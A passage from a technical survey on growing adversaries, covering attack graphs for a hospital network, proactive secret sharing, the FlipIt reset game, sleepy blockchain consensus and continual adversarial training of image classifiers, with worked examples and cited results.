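One of their examples has three machines. Suppose the first is the intruder's own computer, outside a hospital's firewall, and the other two are a ward server and a records server inside it. Remote logins across the firewall set off an alarm, but logins between the two servers don't. The intruder wants full control of the records server and knows four exploits. An SSH exploit gives full control of the ward server through a flaw in its remote-login service. An FTP exploit plants a file that makes a server trust every other machine. A remote-login exploit gives ordinary user access to a server that trusts the machine the intruder is using. A local exploit turns user access to the records server into full control.

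To find out what the intruder can reach, the analyst marks every fact that is true at the start. In each round, the analyst applies every exploit whose preconditions are marked and then marks its effects. The process stops when a round adds nothing new.

| Round | Exploits now possible | New facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | SSH exploit on the ward server, FTP exploit on both servers | Intruder controls the ward server, and both servers trust every machine |
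| 2 | Remote login to the records server | Intruder has user access to the records server |
| 3 | Local exploit on the records server | Intruder controls the records server |

The intruder can use the FTP exploit on the records server, log in from outside and run the local exploit. That takes three exploits and sets off the alarm. The intruder can avoid the alarm by capturing the ward server first and logging in from there, which takes four exploits. Every route ends with the local exploit, so the hospital can block them all by fixing the flaw it uses on the records server. Fixing the SSH flaw would block only the routes that avoid the alarm.

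### What monotonicity saves

The example has 60 facts, each true or false, which gives 2⁶⁰ possible combinations, or about a billion billion. If using one exploit could block another, the order of the exploits would matter, and an analyst might have to explore a large part of those combinations. Under monotonicity, using an exploit never hurts the intruder, so the analyst can apply all the available exploits at once and keep a single growing list of facts.

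The process ends when a round marks nothing new. Ammann and colleagues put the worst case at the number of exploits times the square of the number of facts. With 60 facts and 30 exploits (counting each combination of machines separately), that is 108,000 steps. An earlier method used a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can get into. For a network of five machines and eight exploits, it took two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. The new representation needs at most 229 nodes for the same network, one for each fact.

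The analyst can quickly find an attack with no superfluous steps, but finding the attack with the fewest steps is still NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The number of exploits to consider also grows with the square of the number of machines when each exploit involves two machines, and with the cube when each involves three.

The capability set C(t) doesn't have to grow when the list of marked facts grows from round to round, because C(t) contained the whole three-round break-in from the first day. C(t) grows when the intruder learns a new exploit. The analyst can then add that exploit and repeat the marking, which will produce the same list or a longer one. In the example, an intruder who doesn't know the SSH exploit can still take the records server, but only by setting off the alarm. Learning the SSH exploit lets it get in unnoticed.

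Monotonicity isn't strictly true, even in this example. The SSH exploit crashes the service it attacks, so it shouldn't work twice. Ammann and colleagues treat it as monotonic anyway, because an intruder with full control of the machine can usually restart the service. Port forwarding, in which an intruder relays traffic through a machine that the victim trusts, is another exception. It uses up a free port on the relay, but the intruder can switch the port back and forth between two victims. A third exception is Code Green, an exploit that patches the vulnerability it used, which keeps out other attackers but not the one already inside.

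The group's laboratory had spent more than a year encoding exploits from courses for penetration testers, and had found none that fit the monotonicity assumption worse than port forwarding or Code Green. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* is more critical, arguing that methods based on monotonicity can't represent real-world situations. It proposes a more expressive set of rules, which it describes as faster than model checking.

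An analyst who ignores how exploits interfere with one another errs on the safe side. The graph may include routes that wouldn't work in practice, but it won't omit a working route made up of listed exploits. The hospital may then patch something that didn't need it. A missing exploit is more dangerous, because the graph can't show routes that depend on a flaw nobody has reported.

Ammann and colleagues also leave out the possibility that someone catches the intruder. Monotonicity describes how exploits affect one another, so it doesn't cover a hospital disconnecting the ward server after round 1.

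### Taking machines back

A mobile adversary can hold only a limited number of machines in any one period, though over time it may hold every machine at some point. For this limit to be realistic, the defender has to recover machines at least as fast as the adversary infects them. Ostrovsky and Yung call the situation hopeless if recovery is slower, because the adversary would eventually hold the whole network at once.

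In their model, the adversary can't tamper with the clean software that a rebooted machine loads, or predict its new random numbers. As evidence that recovery can keep up, they cite a study of computer viruses in which infections grew exponentially at first, then levelled off at some fraction of the machines. This study is weaker evidence about human intruders, who choose their targets and may hide until they control enough machines.

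An intruder keeps whatever they copied from a machine even after it is cleaned, so clinics that split a key between them have to replace their shares regularly. Proactive secret sharing lets them do this without changing the key. Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues, in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks, Revisited*, credit Ostrovsky and Yung with the first such scheme. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues developed an efficient version for secrets such as signing keys and medical records in *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995).

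### Changing the shares but not the secret

A small example in arithmetic modulo 11 illustrates the method. Each calculation ends by dividing by 11 and keeping the remainder, so 14 becomes 3 and −6 becomes 5.

Suppose the secret is 5, and any two of three clinics should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random slope, here 3, and gives clinic x the value of

5 + 3x.

The shares are 8, 0 and 3. Any two clinics can find the line through their points and read its value at x = 0, which is the secret. Clinics 1 and 2 can do this by doubling the first share and subtracting the second, which gives 2 × 8 − 0 = 16, or 5 modulo 11. A single share reveals nothing about the secret, because every possible secret has a line through that point.

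To refresh the shares, the clinics add a random line that is zero at x = 0, here 4x. The new shares are 1, 8 and 4, which lie on 5 + 7x modulo 11. Clinics 1 and 2 can still recover the secret, since 2 × 1 − 8 = −6, which is 5 modulo 11.

Suppose an intruder copied clinic 1's share before the refresh and clinic 2's share after it. Both are 8, so the calculation gives 2 × 8 − 8 = 8, which is wrong. The intruder can't correct the error because it doesn't know which slope the clinics added. Each of the eleven slopes was equally likely and leads to a different secret, so the two shares leave all eleven secrets equally likely.

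The clinics choose the slope of 4 jointly. Each picks its own slope, say 1, 6 and 8, and these add up to 15, which is 4 modulo 11. Each clinic then sends every other clinic the amount to add to that clinic's share. Once all the clinics have updated their shares, they erase the old shares and the amounts they added.

An intruder inside clinic 1 during the refresh sees the amounts sent to that clinic, which in this small example reveal all the slopes. The intruder can then convert old shares into new ones. Herzberg and colleagues therefore count a server that is corrupt during a refresh as corrupt in the periods both before and after it.

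A corrupt clinic might also try to destroy the key. If it contributed 2 + 6x instead of 6x, the secret would change from 5 to 7. To prevent this, each clinic publishes its slope in a one-way encoded form. The others can check the amounts they received against it without learning the slope, and the check fails if the line isn't zero at x = 0. A clinic that receives a bad amount can accuse the sender, which can respond by revealing the disputed amount. Everyone can then see which clinic is lying, and the clinics leave out the liar's contribution.

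### What refreshing depends on

If clinic 2 doesn't erase its old share, 0, an intruder who already has clinic 1's old share can copy clinic 2's and recover the secret, no matter how many times the shares have been refreshed since.

A clinic that has lost its share must be able to recover it from other honest clinics without learning the secret. Suppose clinic 3 has lost its new share, 4. Clinics 1 and 2 can't just send it their own shares, since any two shares reveal the secret. Instead, each adds to its share the value of a random line that is zero at x = 3, such as 2(x − 3). Clinic 1 sends 1 + 7 = 8, and clinic 2 sends 8 + 9 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11. The line through these two points has the value 4 at x = 3, so clinic 3 recovers its share. At x = 0 the line has the value 10, from which clinic 3 learns nothing about the secret.

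Refreshing doesn't remove an intruder either. An intruder who stays in clinic 1 gets its new share each time and needs to break into only one more clinic. The scheme relies on the system's managers to reboot a corrupt server and reinstall the correct programs and public keys. The protocol exposes servers that break its rules, but an intruder who only reads data and follows the rules may go unnoticed.

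The refresh period also has to be shorter than the time an attacker needs to reach the threshold. For a secret that must last five years, weekly refreshing cuts the time an attacker has from five years to one week. Suppose an attacker needs three shares, takes four days for each break-in, and has to start from nothing after every refresh. It needs twelve days, so a weekly refresh is enough. If it learns to break in within two days, it needs only six days, and the clinics have to refresh more often.

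An adversary that gains computing power can undo past refreshes. The clinics encrypt the amounts to add before sending them to each other, but an eavesdropper can record those messages. If it can later decrypt them, it can work out the slopes and combine shares it stole in different weeks. Herzberg and colleagues rule this out by assuming the adversary can't break the encryption.

Their scheme also requires that fewer than half of the servers are corrupt in any period. Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues (2016) later presented a version that tolerates a dishonest majority.

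### Recovery that comes too late

A weekly refresh helps only if it happens on schedule. Herzberg and colleagues assume that the servers share a common clock and that every message arrives immediately. Designers of Internet protocols often use the asynchronous model instead, which sets no limit on how long a message or a calculation may take, or on how far a clock may drift. A protocol that is correct in this model doesn't break just because the network is slow.

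Sousa, Neves and Veríssimo (2005), in *How Resilient are Distributed f Fault/Intrusion-Tolerant Systems?*, argue that such a system can't guarantee recovery in time. Suppose it can tolerate f compromised servers. They call it exhaustion-safe if every possible run ends before the number of compromised servers reaches f + 1. Sousa, Neves and colleagues (2006), in *On the Resilience of Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, write this condition as

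T_exec < T_exh for every run,

where T_exec is how long the system runs and T_exh is how long it takes until too many servers are compromised. In the asynchronous model, T_exec has no upper limit. If attackers can always compromise f + 1 servers within some finite time, T_exh does have one. The model therefore allows runs that last too long.

Regular recovery is supposed to keep postponing T_exh. But if the recovery procedure is itself asynchronous, nothing limits how late it may start or how long it may take, and an attacker can deliberately delay it.

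An attack on CODEX illustrates this. CODEX divides a private key among servers and refreshes the shares with an asynchronous protocol called APSS. One attacker visits f + 1 servers in turn and slows down their clocks, then temporarily cuts the servers off from the rest of the system. A second attacker visits the same servers one by one and copies a share from each. Because the next refresh isn't due yet by the slowed clocks, all the shares belong to the same period and together reveal the key. An asynchronous system is supposed to tolerate both slow clocks and broken connections.

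Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse designed the protocol in *APSS* because attackers can delay messages or slow down processors. It tolerates some attacks of this kind that defeat synchronous schemes. A late refresh under APSS still produces correct shares, but the protocol can't ensure that refreshes happen on time. Sousa and colleagues accept that a system without such a guarantee may work correctly for its whole life. They also point out that synchronous systems are vulnerable too, since an attacker may be able to cause longer delays than the designers allowed for.

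They split the system in two. The main service stays asynchronous, while a small, better protected subsystem with dependable timing starts each recovery. They built a prototype for secret sharing, which withstood several kinds of attack. The designers still have to assume that recovery will be on time, but only for a component small enough to protect well. If an attacker can tamper with that component's clock, recovery may again come too late.

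Recovery that runs on schedule can still be too slow for an adversary whose capabilities grow. Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, in *Resilient Intrusion Tolerance through Proactive and Reactive Recovery*, note that earlier designs work only if servers recover faster than a maximum rate of compromise that the designer assumes when the system goes into service. If an attacker later exceeds that rate, the original schedule is no longer adequate. They therefore add reactive recovery, in which servers also restart others that they detect or suspect are compromised. This can catch a fast attacker early, but only if the attacker does something suspicious. Alkoudsi, Fohler and Volp, in *Tolerating Resource Exhaustion Attacks in the Time-Triggered Architecture*, fit both scheduled and reactive recovery into an existing architecture without extensive changes.

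### When to reset a machine that may be compromised

A hospital often has to decide when to reinstall a server without knowing whether anyone has broken into it. The game FlipIt, by van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), models this decision. An attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a server or a key. Either can move at any time, and whoever moved last has control. Neither sees the other's moves, so a player has to move to find out who was in control. Each move carries a penalty, and a player's score is the fraction of time it has control minus its penalties per unit of time.

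Suppose an attacker must control a hospital's server for more than four days on average to gain from breaking in, and the hospital reinstalls the server every seven days. An attacker who doesn't know when the next reinstall is due will keep control for three and a half days on average, and so does better not to attack.

An attacker who learns the schedule can break in just after each reinstallation and control the hospital's server for almost the whole week, at a cost of four days.

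The hospital can respond by making the intervals random. If it draws them from an exponential distribution with an average of seven days, knowing when the last reinstallation took place doesn't help to predict the next. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker then does best by breaking in at regular intervals and ignoring what it has learned about the hospital's moves. With the costs above, the attacker's best interval is about thirteen days, which gives it control of the server 44 per cent of the time.

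Against an attacker who learns nothing during the game, however, regular resets do better than any other schedule that has the same average rate and draws its intervals independently from one distribution. In this example, regular resets keep the attacker out entirely, while the random schedule lets it in. The better choice for a hospital therefore depends on whether intruders can find out when it resets its machines.

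The hospital can deter even a well-informed attacker by resetting the server more often than every four days, because no break-in would be worth the effort. This makes sense only if resets are a small burden. If each reset is as bad for the hospital as losing half a day of control, resetting every three and a half days uses up a seventh of what the server is worth to it. If each is as bad as losing three and a half days, nothing is left. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise defenders to make their own moves much less burdensome than the attacker's. They recommend virtual machines, which are simulated computers that a hospital can quickly rebuild from a clean copy.

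This example keeps the attacker's costs fixed, but real attackers may get better tools. If the cost of a break-in falls from four days of control to two, the hospital has to reset the server twice as often to deter it, which doubles the expense. Once a break-in costs fewer days of control than a reset, deterring a well-informed attacker costs more than the server is worth.

Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to resetting passwords, replacing cryptographic keys and rebuilding virtual machines. Frequent resets suit virtual machines better than passwords, because staff who have to think of a new password every few days will probably choose weaker ones, which makes the attacker's next move easier.

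The scoring suits a server that the attacker wants to keep using, for example to attack other machines, but not a psychiatric record, which an intruder can copy in a minute and keep after the hospital has reinstalled everything. The basic game also has only one resource, so it can't represent the secret-sharing example, in which an intruder who captures one of the three clinics still can't recover the key. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extends the game to systems with several resources.

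## Consensus protocols in which corrupt participants become more numerous

A blockchain is a list of transactions, grouped into blocks, that many computers keep jointly. The clinics that shared a key could plan for a fixed number of intruders because they knew how many clinics there were, but the computers running a blockchain can't, since their number may grow from a few dozen to a million. If one newcomer in three works for an attacker, the attacker's machines multiply along with everyone else's. Researchers who study this problem use the technical term "growing adversary".

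### Agreement among nodes that come and go

The computers that run a blockchain's consensus protocol, called nodes, have to agree on a log, which lists the blocks in order. The protocol is safe if honest nodes never accept logs that contradict each other. It is live if everything an honest node submits eventually appears in the log.

Older protocols assume that honest nodes are always online, so a node can wait for votes from more than half of a known membership. The sleepy model, which Pass and Shi introduced in 2017, drops that assumption. A fixed list names all the eligible nodes and their public keys, but only some of them are awake at any moment, and the adversary chooses which. Sleeping nodes neither compute nor send messages, and nobody knows how many nodes are awake. According to *Optimal Good-Case Latency for Sleepy Consensus* (Efron, Neu and colleagues, 2025), the leading blockchains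 Ethereum and Cardano use this model.

Consensus in the sleepy model requires every message to arrive within a known time, Δ. Without that limit, consensus is impossible because a node that receives no messages can't determine whether the other nodes are asleep or their messages are late.

### Costless simulation

Adding a block to Bitcoin requires a long computer search, known as proof of work, and the search for one block can't be reused for another. An attacker replacing five years of history would therefore have to do a comparable amount of work. Proof-of-stake blockchains rely instead on signatures from nodes whose owners have deposited money. Signing takes almost no computing, so a corrupt node that first comes online in 2026 can sign all the messages it would have sent if it had been online since 2021. Researchers call this costless simulation.

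An honest node that has just woken up may then receive two histories, both with valid signatures. Honest nodes built one over five years, and corrupt nodes put the other together that morning.

The original sleepy model limits the adversary severely. Corrupt nodes must always number fewer than half of the lowest number of nodes ever awake. *Towards Practical Sleepy BFT* (Malkhi, Momose and Ren, 2023) points out that this limit does not rise as a system becomes popular. If 40 nodes were awake at the start and a million are awake a few years later, no more than 19 may ever be corrupt. Without the limit, 41 corrupt nodes that joined later could outvote the original 40 in a fabricated version of the first day.

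### Counting corrupt nodes over a period

Malkhi and colleagues replaced this limit with one that can rise. Let nₜ be the number of nodes awake at time t. At every t, the corrupt nodes awake at any time from

t − T_f to t + T_b

must number fewer than αnₜ, where α is the fraction that the protocol tolerates. The forward period T_f covers nodes that were awake before t and may have left the adversary a way to send messages in their names. The backward period T_b covers nodes that wake after t and fabricate messages dated t.

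| | T_f | T_b | α | Corrupt nodes allowed when a million are awake, after a start with 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original sleepy model | ∞ | ∞ | 1/2 | 19 |
| Bitcoin | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 499,999, if all have equal computing power |
| Malkhi and colleagues | ∞ | 11Δ | 1/2 | 499,999, including all earlier ones |

The protocol achieves a short T_b by ignoring old messages. It runs in views, periods of 10Δ in which the nodes try to add one block. Every step depends only on messages from the last 11Δ, so the adversary gains nothing by fabricating older ones. Protocols that choose the longest chain of blocks can't do this, because they compare entire histories.

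Growth still can't be too sudden. Ethereum allows four seconds for Δ, which would make T_b 44 seconds. Suppose 1,500 nodes are awake, and within 44 seconds 1,000 corrupt nodes and 10,000 honest ones join them. The condition fails because the 1,000 corrupt nodes are compared with the 1,500 that were awake before the others joined. The same period also covers a node that votes honestly, is corrupted twenty seconds later and then signs a contradictory vote.

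Another defence is for nodes to replace their signing keys regularly and erase the old ones, so that an attacker who captures a node can't sign messages with past dates. But a node that has been asleep for a year still has last year's key. Malkhi and colleagues note that this defence works in the sleepy model only if the adversary can't capture a waking node before it updates its key.

In *TOB-SVD* (D'Amato, Tran and colleagues, 2023), a "growing adversary" is one whose set of corrupt nodes never shrinks. This is the growth condition for C(t) applied to nodes instead of capabilities, except that the set never has to grow. The set can grow but must stay below half of the active nodes. None of these protocols would be secure if the adversary's share rose from 30 to 60 per cent.

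### Voting without a known total

A node that doesn't know how many others are awake can only compare the votes for a block with all the votes it has received. Corrupt nodes can exploit this by sending their votes to only some nodes. Suppose 60 honest and 40 corrupt nodes are awake, and 31 of the honest ones vote for a block. The corrupt nodes vote against it, but send their votes to node B and not to node A. Node A receives 31 votes for the block out of 60, which is a majority, while B receives 31 out of 100.

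Momose and Ren solved this in 2022 by having nodes count at different times. All nodes forward the votes they receive. A counts the votes for the block at time Δ but waits until 3Δ to count all the voters. B makes both counts at 2Δ. By then B has received every supporting vote that A counted, and by 3Δ A has heard about every voter that B counted. So if A counts a majority for the block, B does too. In the example, A learns of the other 40 voters in time and doesn't accept the block.

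A node that was asleep at Δ has no early count. Malkhi and colleagues therefore have the nodes that were awake publish their counts, and a node that wakes later uses the median. Since most of the reports come from honest nodes, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest counts.

The newer protocol also makes decisions faster. Momose and Ren's protocol ran five rounds of agreement, each with several exchanges of messages, before it accepted a block. In the newer protocol, nodes can accept a block after one such round, and they use two more to make sure that later blocks don't contradict it. This reduced the shortest possible delay from at least 16Δ to 4Δ (from at least 64 seconds to 16 if Δ is four seconds) and the expected delay from 32Δ to 14Δ.

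D'Amato and colleagues reduced the expected delay further, to 10Δ, although their best case is 6Δ. Their protocol needs only one phase of voting per block in the best case, compared with three for Malkhi and colleagues. Having fewer phases saves time in a large blockchain, where votes must be collected and combined.

Some recent work does not let the number of corrupt nodes grow. Efron and colleagues assume that the corrupt nodes are fixed at the start and never sleep. They proved that three rounds of messages are enough for an honest leader to get a value accepted whenever most awake nodes are honest, and that two rounds are enough only if at least 62 per cent of them are.

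### Why the number can rise but not fall

With an infinite T_f, the drawback mentioned earlier remains, because every node that the adversary has ever used still counts against the limit. Suppose a million nodes are awake and 400,000 of them are corrupt. Later only 300,000 are awake, and 50,000 of those are corrupt. Five out of six awake nodes are now honest, but the condition fails. If the corrupt nodes gave the adversary their keys before going to sleep, it can sign for 400,000 nodes and outvote the 250,000 honest ones.

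Malkhi and colleagues proved that no protocol can avoid this if the adversary can take keys and its computing power isn't limited as it would be under proof of work. Suppose ten honest nodes are always awake, while ten corrupt nodes wake one at a time, at long intervals, and each hands over its key before going back to sleep. Corrupt nodes are never more than a small minority of the awake nodes, but the adversary ends up with ten keys and can write a complete history in which those ten nodes were always awake.

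A newcomer then receives two histories, each with ten signers. If the two groups had swapped roles, the newcomer would have received the same messages. Any rule that picks the honest history in one case therefore picks the false one in the other.

### An adversary that never gets the keys

Efron and Pitassi (2025), in *Fully-Fluctuating Participation in Sleepy Consensus*, changed the adversary instead of the protocol. Their external adversary can make a corrupt node sign anything while the node is awake, but it never obtains the node's key, so it can't get new signatures while the node is asleep. The set of corrupt nodes is fixed before the protocol starts, which makes the adversary static, but the number of corrupt nodes awake can rise and fall.

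A corrupt node can sign messages for next year before it goes to sleep, so keeping the keys away from the adversary isn't enough. If the number of awake corrupt nodes only falls, unpredictable blocks solve the problem. Each block's proposer uses its secret key to calculate a random value from the previous block, and includes that value in the new one. Corrupt nodes can't sign a convincing continuation far in advance, because they can't predict the values that honest nodes will add.

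When the number of corrupt participants can both rise and fall, Efron and Pitassi use verifiable delay functions. Like Rivest's puzzle, these functions require many steps that nobody can do in parallel, but anyone can check the answer quickly. In every time slot, the awake nodes apply the function to values from the previous slot, then sign and send the results. A node can't sign the value for slot 1,000 until the nodes have worked through the earlier slots, so its signature shows that it was awake at about that time.

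To tolerate a growing number of corrupt nodes, the protocol assumes that they can't compute the function any faster than honest ones. An attacker with faster hardware could sign values for slots that honest nodes hadn't reached. Rivest's puzzle, which was solved fifteen years early, shows how hard it is to forecast that kind of speed.

### Challenges in place of delay functions

In September 2026, Nieto and colleagues removed the assumption about speed. In their protocol, node A sends node C a fresh random number to sign. C can't have signed the number before receiving it, so a valid reply shows A that C is awake.

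The reply proves nothing to node B, because A might be corrupt and might have given C the number last week. So B also sends a number, which A passes on to C. If C signs both numbers, A can forward the signature to B, and B can check it against the number it sent.

Graded wakeness extends this to all the nodes. They all send out random numbers, forward the ones they receive for two rounds, and then sign every number that has reached them. Each node then makes three lists of the nodes it considers awake:

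| List | Nodes on A's list have signed |
| --- | --- |
| Strict | Every number that A had received by round 2 |
| Middle | Every number that A had received by round 1 |
| Loose | A's own number |

Any number that B had by round 1 reached A by round 2. Every node on A's strict list is therefore on B's middle list, and by the same reasoning every node on B's middle list is on A's loose list. A accepts a block only if the block's supporters on A's strict list outnumber half of the voters on A's loose list. If A accepts a block, B therefore also finds a majority for it using its middle list. Votes signed in advance by sleeping nodes don't count, because those nodes are on nobody's list.

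The protocol runs in views of 13 rounds. For any time t, the honest nodes that stay awake from 13 rounds before t until 13 rounds after t must outnumber all the corrupt nodes that are awake at any point in the 13 rounds after t. Nodes that were corrupt earlier but stay asleep during those later 13 rounds no longer count.

Nieto and colleagues aim to show that such a protocol is possible, and leave its speed for later work. It could be very slow. Each view ends with a lottery, in which every node uses its secret key to calculate a random number that others can check but not predict. The undecided nodes adopt the proposal of the node with the highest number. A corrupt node can calculate its numbers for future views before it goes to sleep, and the adversary can then wake whichever node has a winning one. In the worst case, an honest node wins only one view in n, where n is the number of eligible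 nodes. With 1,000 nodes and four-second rounds, the average wait would be about 14 hours, though the protocol would remain safe during that time.

### Nodes that become honest again

They also let the adversary lose nodes, as a mobile adversary does. A node that becomes honest again starts with a clean state, but the adversary may still have votes that the node signed while it was corrupt. If one of these contradicts the node's new vote, the other nodes will treat it as cheating and ignore both votes. To prevent this, nodes attach each vote to their signatures on the fresh random numbers, which makes the old votes useless.

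Lottery numbers are harder to deal with because an adversary that has visited every node in turn could have collected all their numbers for future views. It would then know every winner in advance and could stop the protocol from ever reaching a decision. Nieto and colleagues therefore assume that, in enough views, some honest node has a lottery number that nobody has calculated early. They consider this a mild assumption because the adversary is unlikely to have visited every node.

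### Would an attacker really be unable to get the keys?

Malkhi and colleagues already doubted that the owners of corrupt nodes would hand over their keys, since they could lose their entire deposits. Efron and Pitassi argue that an attacker could more easily rent a node's cooperation than persuade its owner to give up the key. Nieto and colleagues cite another reason, the fear of slashing, in which a blockchain confiscates the deposit of a node that breaks the rules. None of the three papers tests these arguments against real attacks.

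The arguments are reasonable when node owners take bribes, but not when the attacker owns the nodes. An attacker who has paid the deposits for a thousand nodes already has their keys, and can switch off 999 of the computers and sign for all thousand nodes on the last one. A designer would have to count all thousand as awake for as long as the attacker keeps the keys, so the number of corrupt nodes could no longer fall.

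Malware is another difficulty because it can copy a key without the owner's consent. Nieto and colleagues assume that nodes may recover from malware, so their assumption needs some protection for the key itself, which a device like the signature cards described earlier would provide. Efron and Pitassi's definition fits such a device well because it gives nodes access to signatures but not to keys.

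Deposits also stop deterring owners once they have withdrawn the money, because they can then sell their old keys at no risk. Both papers avoid this case by fixing the list of eligible nodes, but proof-of-stake blockchains usually let owners join and leave. As Nieto and colleagues acknowledge, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden have shown that protocols with a changing membership need time-based cryptography, such as delay functions. A blockchain that lets owners join and leave would probably have to make an assumption about the attacker's speed again.

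## Classifiers and language models facing newly discovered attacks

A corrupt node in a consensus protocol can only send messages or withhold them, so the protocol's designers can list everything it might do. The designers of an image classifier have no such list, because an attacker can alter a picture in many ways that people barely notice, and researchers keep finding new ones.

### Why training against one alteration leaves others open

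Suppose an insurer uses a classifier to check photographs of skin lesions. A dishonest clinic wants the classifier to mistake a harmless mole for a melanoma, so that the insurer pays for surgery. If the clinic has a copy of the classifier, it can turn its photograph of the mole into an adversarial example. The clinic calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, changes the pixels in the direction that raises the error most, and repeats until the classifier gives the wrong answer. A limit on the size of the change keeps the photograph looking the same to a doctor.

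The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer runs the same kind of search on the training pictures and teaches the model to classify the altered versions correctly. But the developer has to decide which alterations the search may make. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) uses four kinds of alteration in its main tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1.

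| Attack | What it may change |
| --- | --- |
| ℓ₂ | The colour values, as long as the squares of all the changes add up to no more than 0.5² |
| ℓ∞ | Every colour value, by at most 8/255 |
| StAdv | The positions of pixels, by shifting them slightly |
| Recolor | The colours, by shifting them slightly |

An ℓ∞ attack that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an ℓ₂ size of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ₂ limit of 0.5. An ℓ₂ attack can change one value by the full 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel exceeds both limits, though a person would hardly notice.

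A model trained only against ℓ₂ attacks classified 91 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly and 69.7 per cent under ℓ₂ attack. Its accuracy was 45 per cent under Recolor, 28 per cent under ℓ∞ and 2 per cent under StAdv. Its union accuracy, the share of pictures it classified correctly under all four attacks, was 1.24 per cent.

Training against several attacks at once, or with methods meant to generalise to unknown attacks, has not solved the problem. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite a benchmark with a wide range of attacks, on which the best defence classified only 3.3 per cent of images correctly under the attack that was most effective against it.

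### A knowledge set that only expands

Dai and colleagues proposed judging defences partly by how quickly they recover, since no single model seems likely to withstand every future attack. They define the attacker knowledge set as the kinds of alteration the attacker knows at a given time. Like the capability set C(t) of a growing adversary, this set can only expand, but it covers only knowledge.

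They call a defence that recovers well "adversarially resilient", and it must meet four conditions when the attacker learns a new attack. Suppose the insurer can tolerate errors on 10 per cent of pictures under familiar attacks and 40 per cent once the new one is included. The model in use must stay within both limits. Within a grace period of, say, two weeks, an updated model must bring the error back to 10 per cent for all attacks, including the new one. Throughout, the error on unaltered pictures must stay below a separate limit.

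Goodfellow argued in 2019 that models should keep changing after deployment. He explained that developers normally freeze them because training updates are unreliable and can ruin a model.

Resilience makes updating especially difficult because the insurer can learn about a new attack only from the pictures people submit. It doesn't have the original photographs or the correct answers, and may have only a few examples. The clinic can also deliberately submit misleading pictures so that training on them damages the model.

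Dai and colleagues therefore defined an easier problem, continual adaptive robustness. The defender has its own knowledge set and learns how each new attack works instead of just seeing examples. It can then run the attack on training pictures whose correct answers it knows, which avoids both the missing answers and the misleading submissions. The grace period and the two limits on error remain.

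### When the grace period starts

A published attack enters the attacker's and the defender's knowledge sets on the same day. An attack that a criminal finds and keeps secret enters only the attacker's set, and one that the insurer's security team finds may at first be only in the defender's. The definitions treat a secret attack very differently.

Suppose the clinic discovers a new alteration in January and uses it until the insurer finds out in October. The insurer updates its model a week later.

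| Definition | January to October | After the insurer finds out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial resilience (2024) | 40% limit for two weeks, then 10% | 10% limit |
| Continual adaptive robustness (2024) | 40% limit | 40% limit for two weeks, then 10% |
| Continual adaptive robustness (2025) | The attack doesn't count | 40% limit for two weeks, then 10% |

Under resilience, the grace period starts when the attacker gains the attack, so the insurer fails in January. Under the 2024 version of continual adaptive robustness, the insurer passes if its old model happens to withstand the secret attack reasonably well. The version Dai and colleagues used in 2025 dates each attack from when the defender discovers it and measures error only on attacks discovered so far, so the insurer could misclassify every picture the clinic altered over nine months and still pass.

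The later definition has a practical reason: a company can't measure its error under an attack it has never heard of. Researchers can measure how a defender handles unknown attacks by withholding some from it during an experiment, as the 2025 experiments did.

### Limiting how far an attack can move the scores

The simplest way to update a model is to fine-tune it on the new attack, but this can make it less robust to old ones. Dai and colleagues tried to prevent this with a method called regularised continual robust training.

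A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. For a given picture, let d₁ be the furthest that one attack can move the list of scores away from the scores for the original, and d₂ the same distance for another attack. If L₁ and L₂ are the model's average losses (a measure of its errors) under the two attacks, and L₁ is the larger, then

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ × (average of d₁ + d₂ over n sample pictures) + D.

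M₁ is the most the loss can change per unit of movement in the scores. If one altered version of a picture has scores within d₁ of the original's and another has scores within d₂, the two versions' scores are at most d₁ + d₂ apart, so their losses differ by at most M₁(d₁ + d₂).

D allows for the fact that n pictures are only a sample:

D = M₂ √(ln(2/ρ) / 2n),

where M₂ is the largest possible loss and ρ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 10,000 pictures, a largest loss of 1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, D is about 0.014.

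A model that performs well against one attack should therefore do nearly as well against another if neither attack can move its scores far. To limit this movement, the method adds a penalty to the usual training loss. The penalty is the average distance that the attack used in training can move the scores, multiplied by a weight λ. The penalty can't replace the usual loss, because a useless model that gave every picture the same scores would have no penalty.

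The theorem requires a continuous loss with a maximum value. The usual training loss has no maximum, and the error rate jumps whenever a different class gets the highest score. So the bound gives a good reason to try the penalty, but it doesn't strictly apply to the accuracy figures below.

### Four attacks, one after another

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the defender knew only ℓ₂ attacks at first, then learned of StAdv, ℓ∞ and Recolor in turn. Initial training took up to 100 passes through the data, and each update took ten.

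Without the penalty, fine-tuning on StAdv alone cut accuracy under ℓ₂ attack from 69.7 to 45.45 per cent. With the penalty, accuracy fell only from 69.84 to 62.22 per cent. The next update, on ℓ∞ alone, cut accuracy under StAdv from 54.5 to 11.17 per cent without the penalty, and from 61.5 to 47.33 per cent with it. Attackers can still use StAdv after the defender moves on to ℓ∞, so losses like these leave the model vulnerable again to earlier attacks.

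The defender still knows how the old attacks work and can keep using them in training. One approach uses a single known attack for each small batch of images, choosing an attack more often if the model handles it badly. A slower approach tries every known attack on each image and trains on the most damaging one. The table compares these approaches with retraining from scratch on all four attacks. The total times for fine-tuning include the initial training.

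| Method | Final union accuracy | Total hours | Hours for the last update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on the newest attack only | 2.49% | 16.14 | 3.11 |
| Fine-tuning on one known attack per batch | 29.44% | 15.69 | 2.34 |
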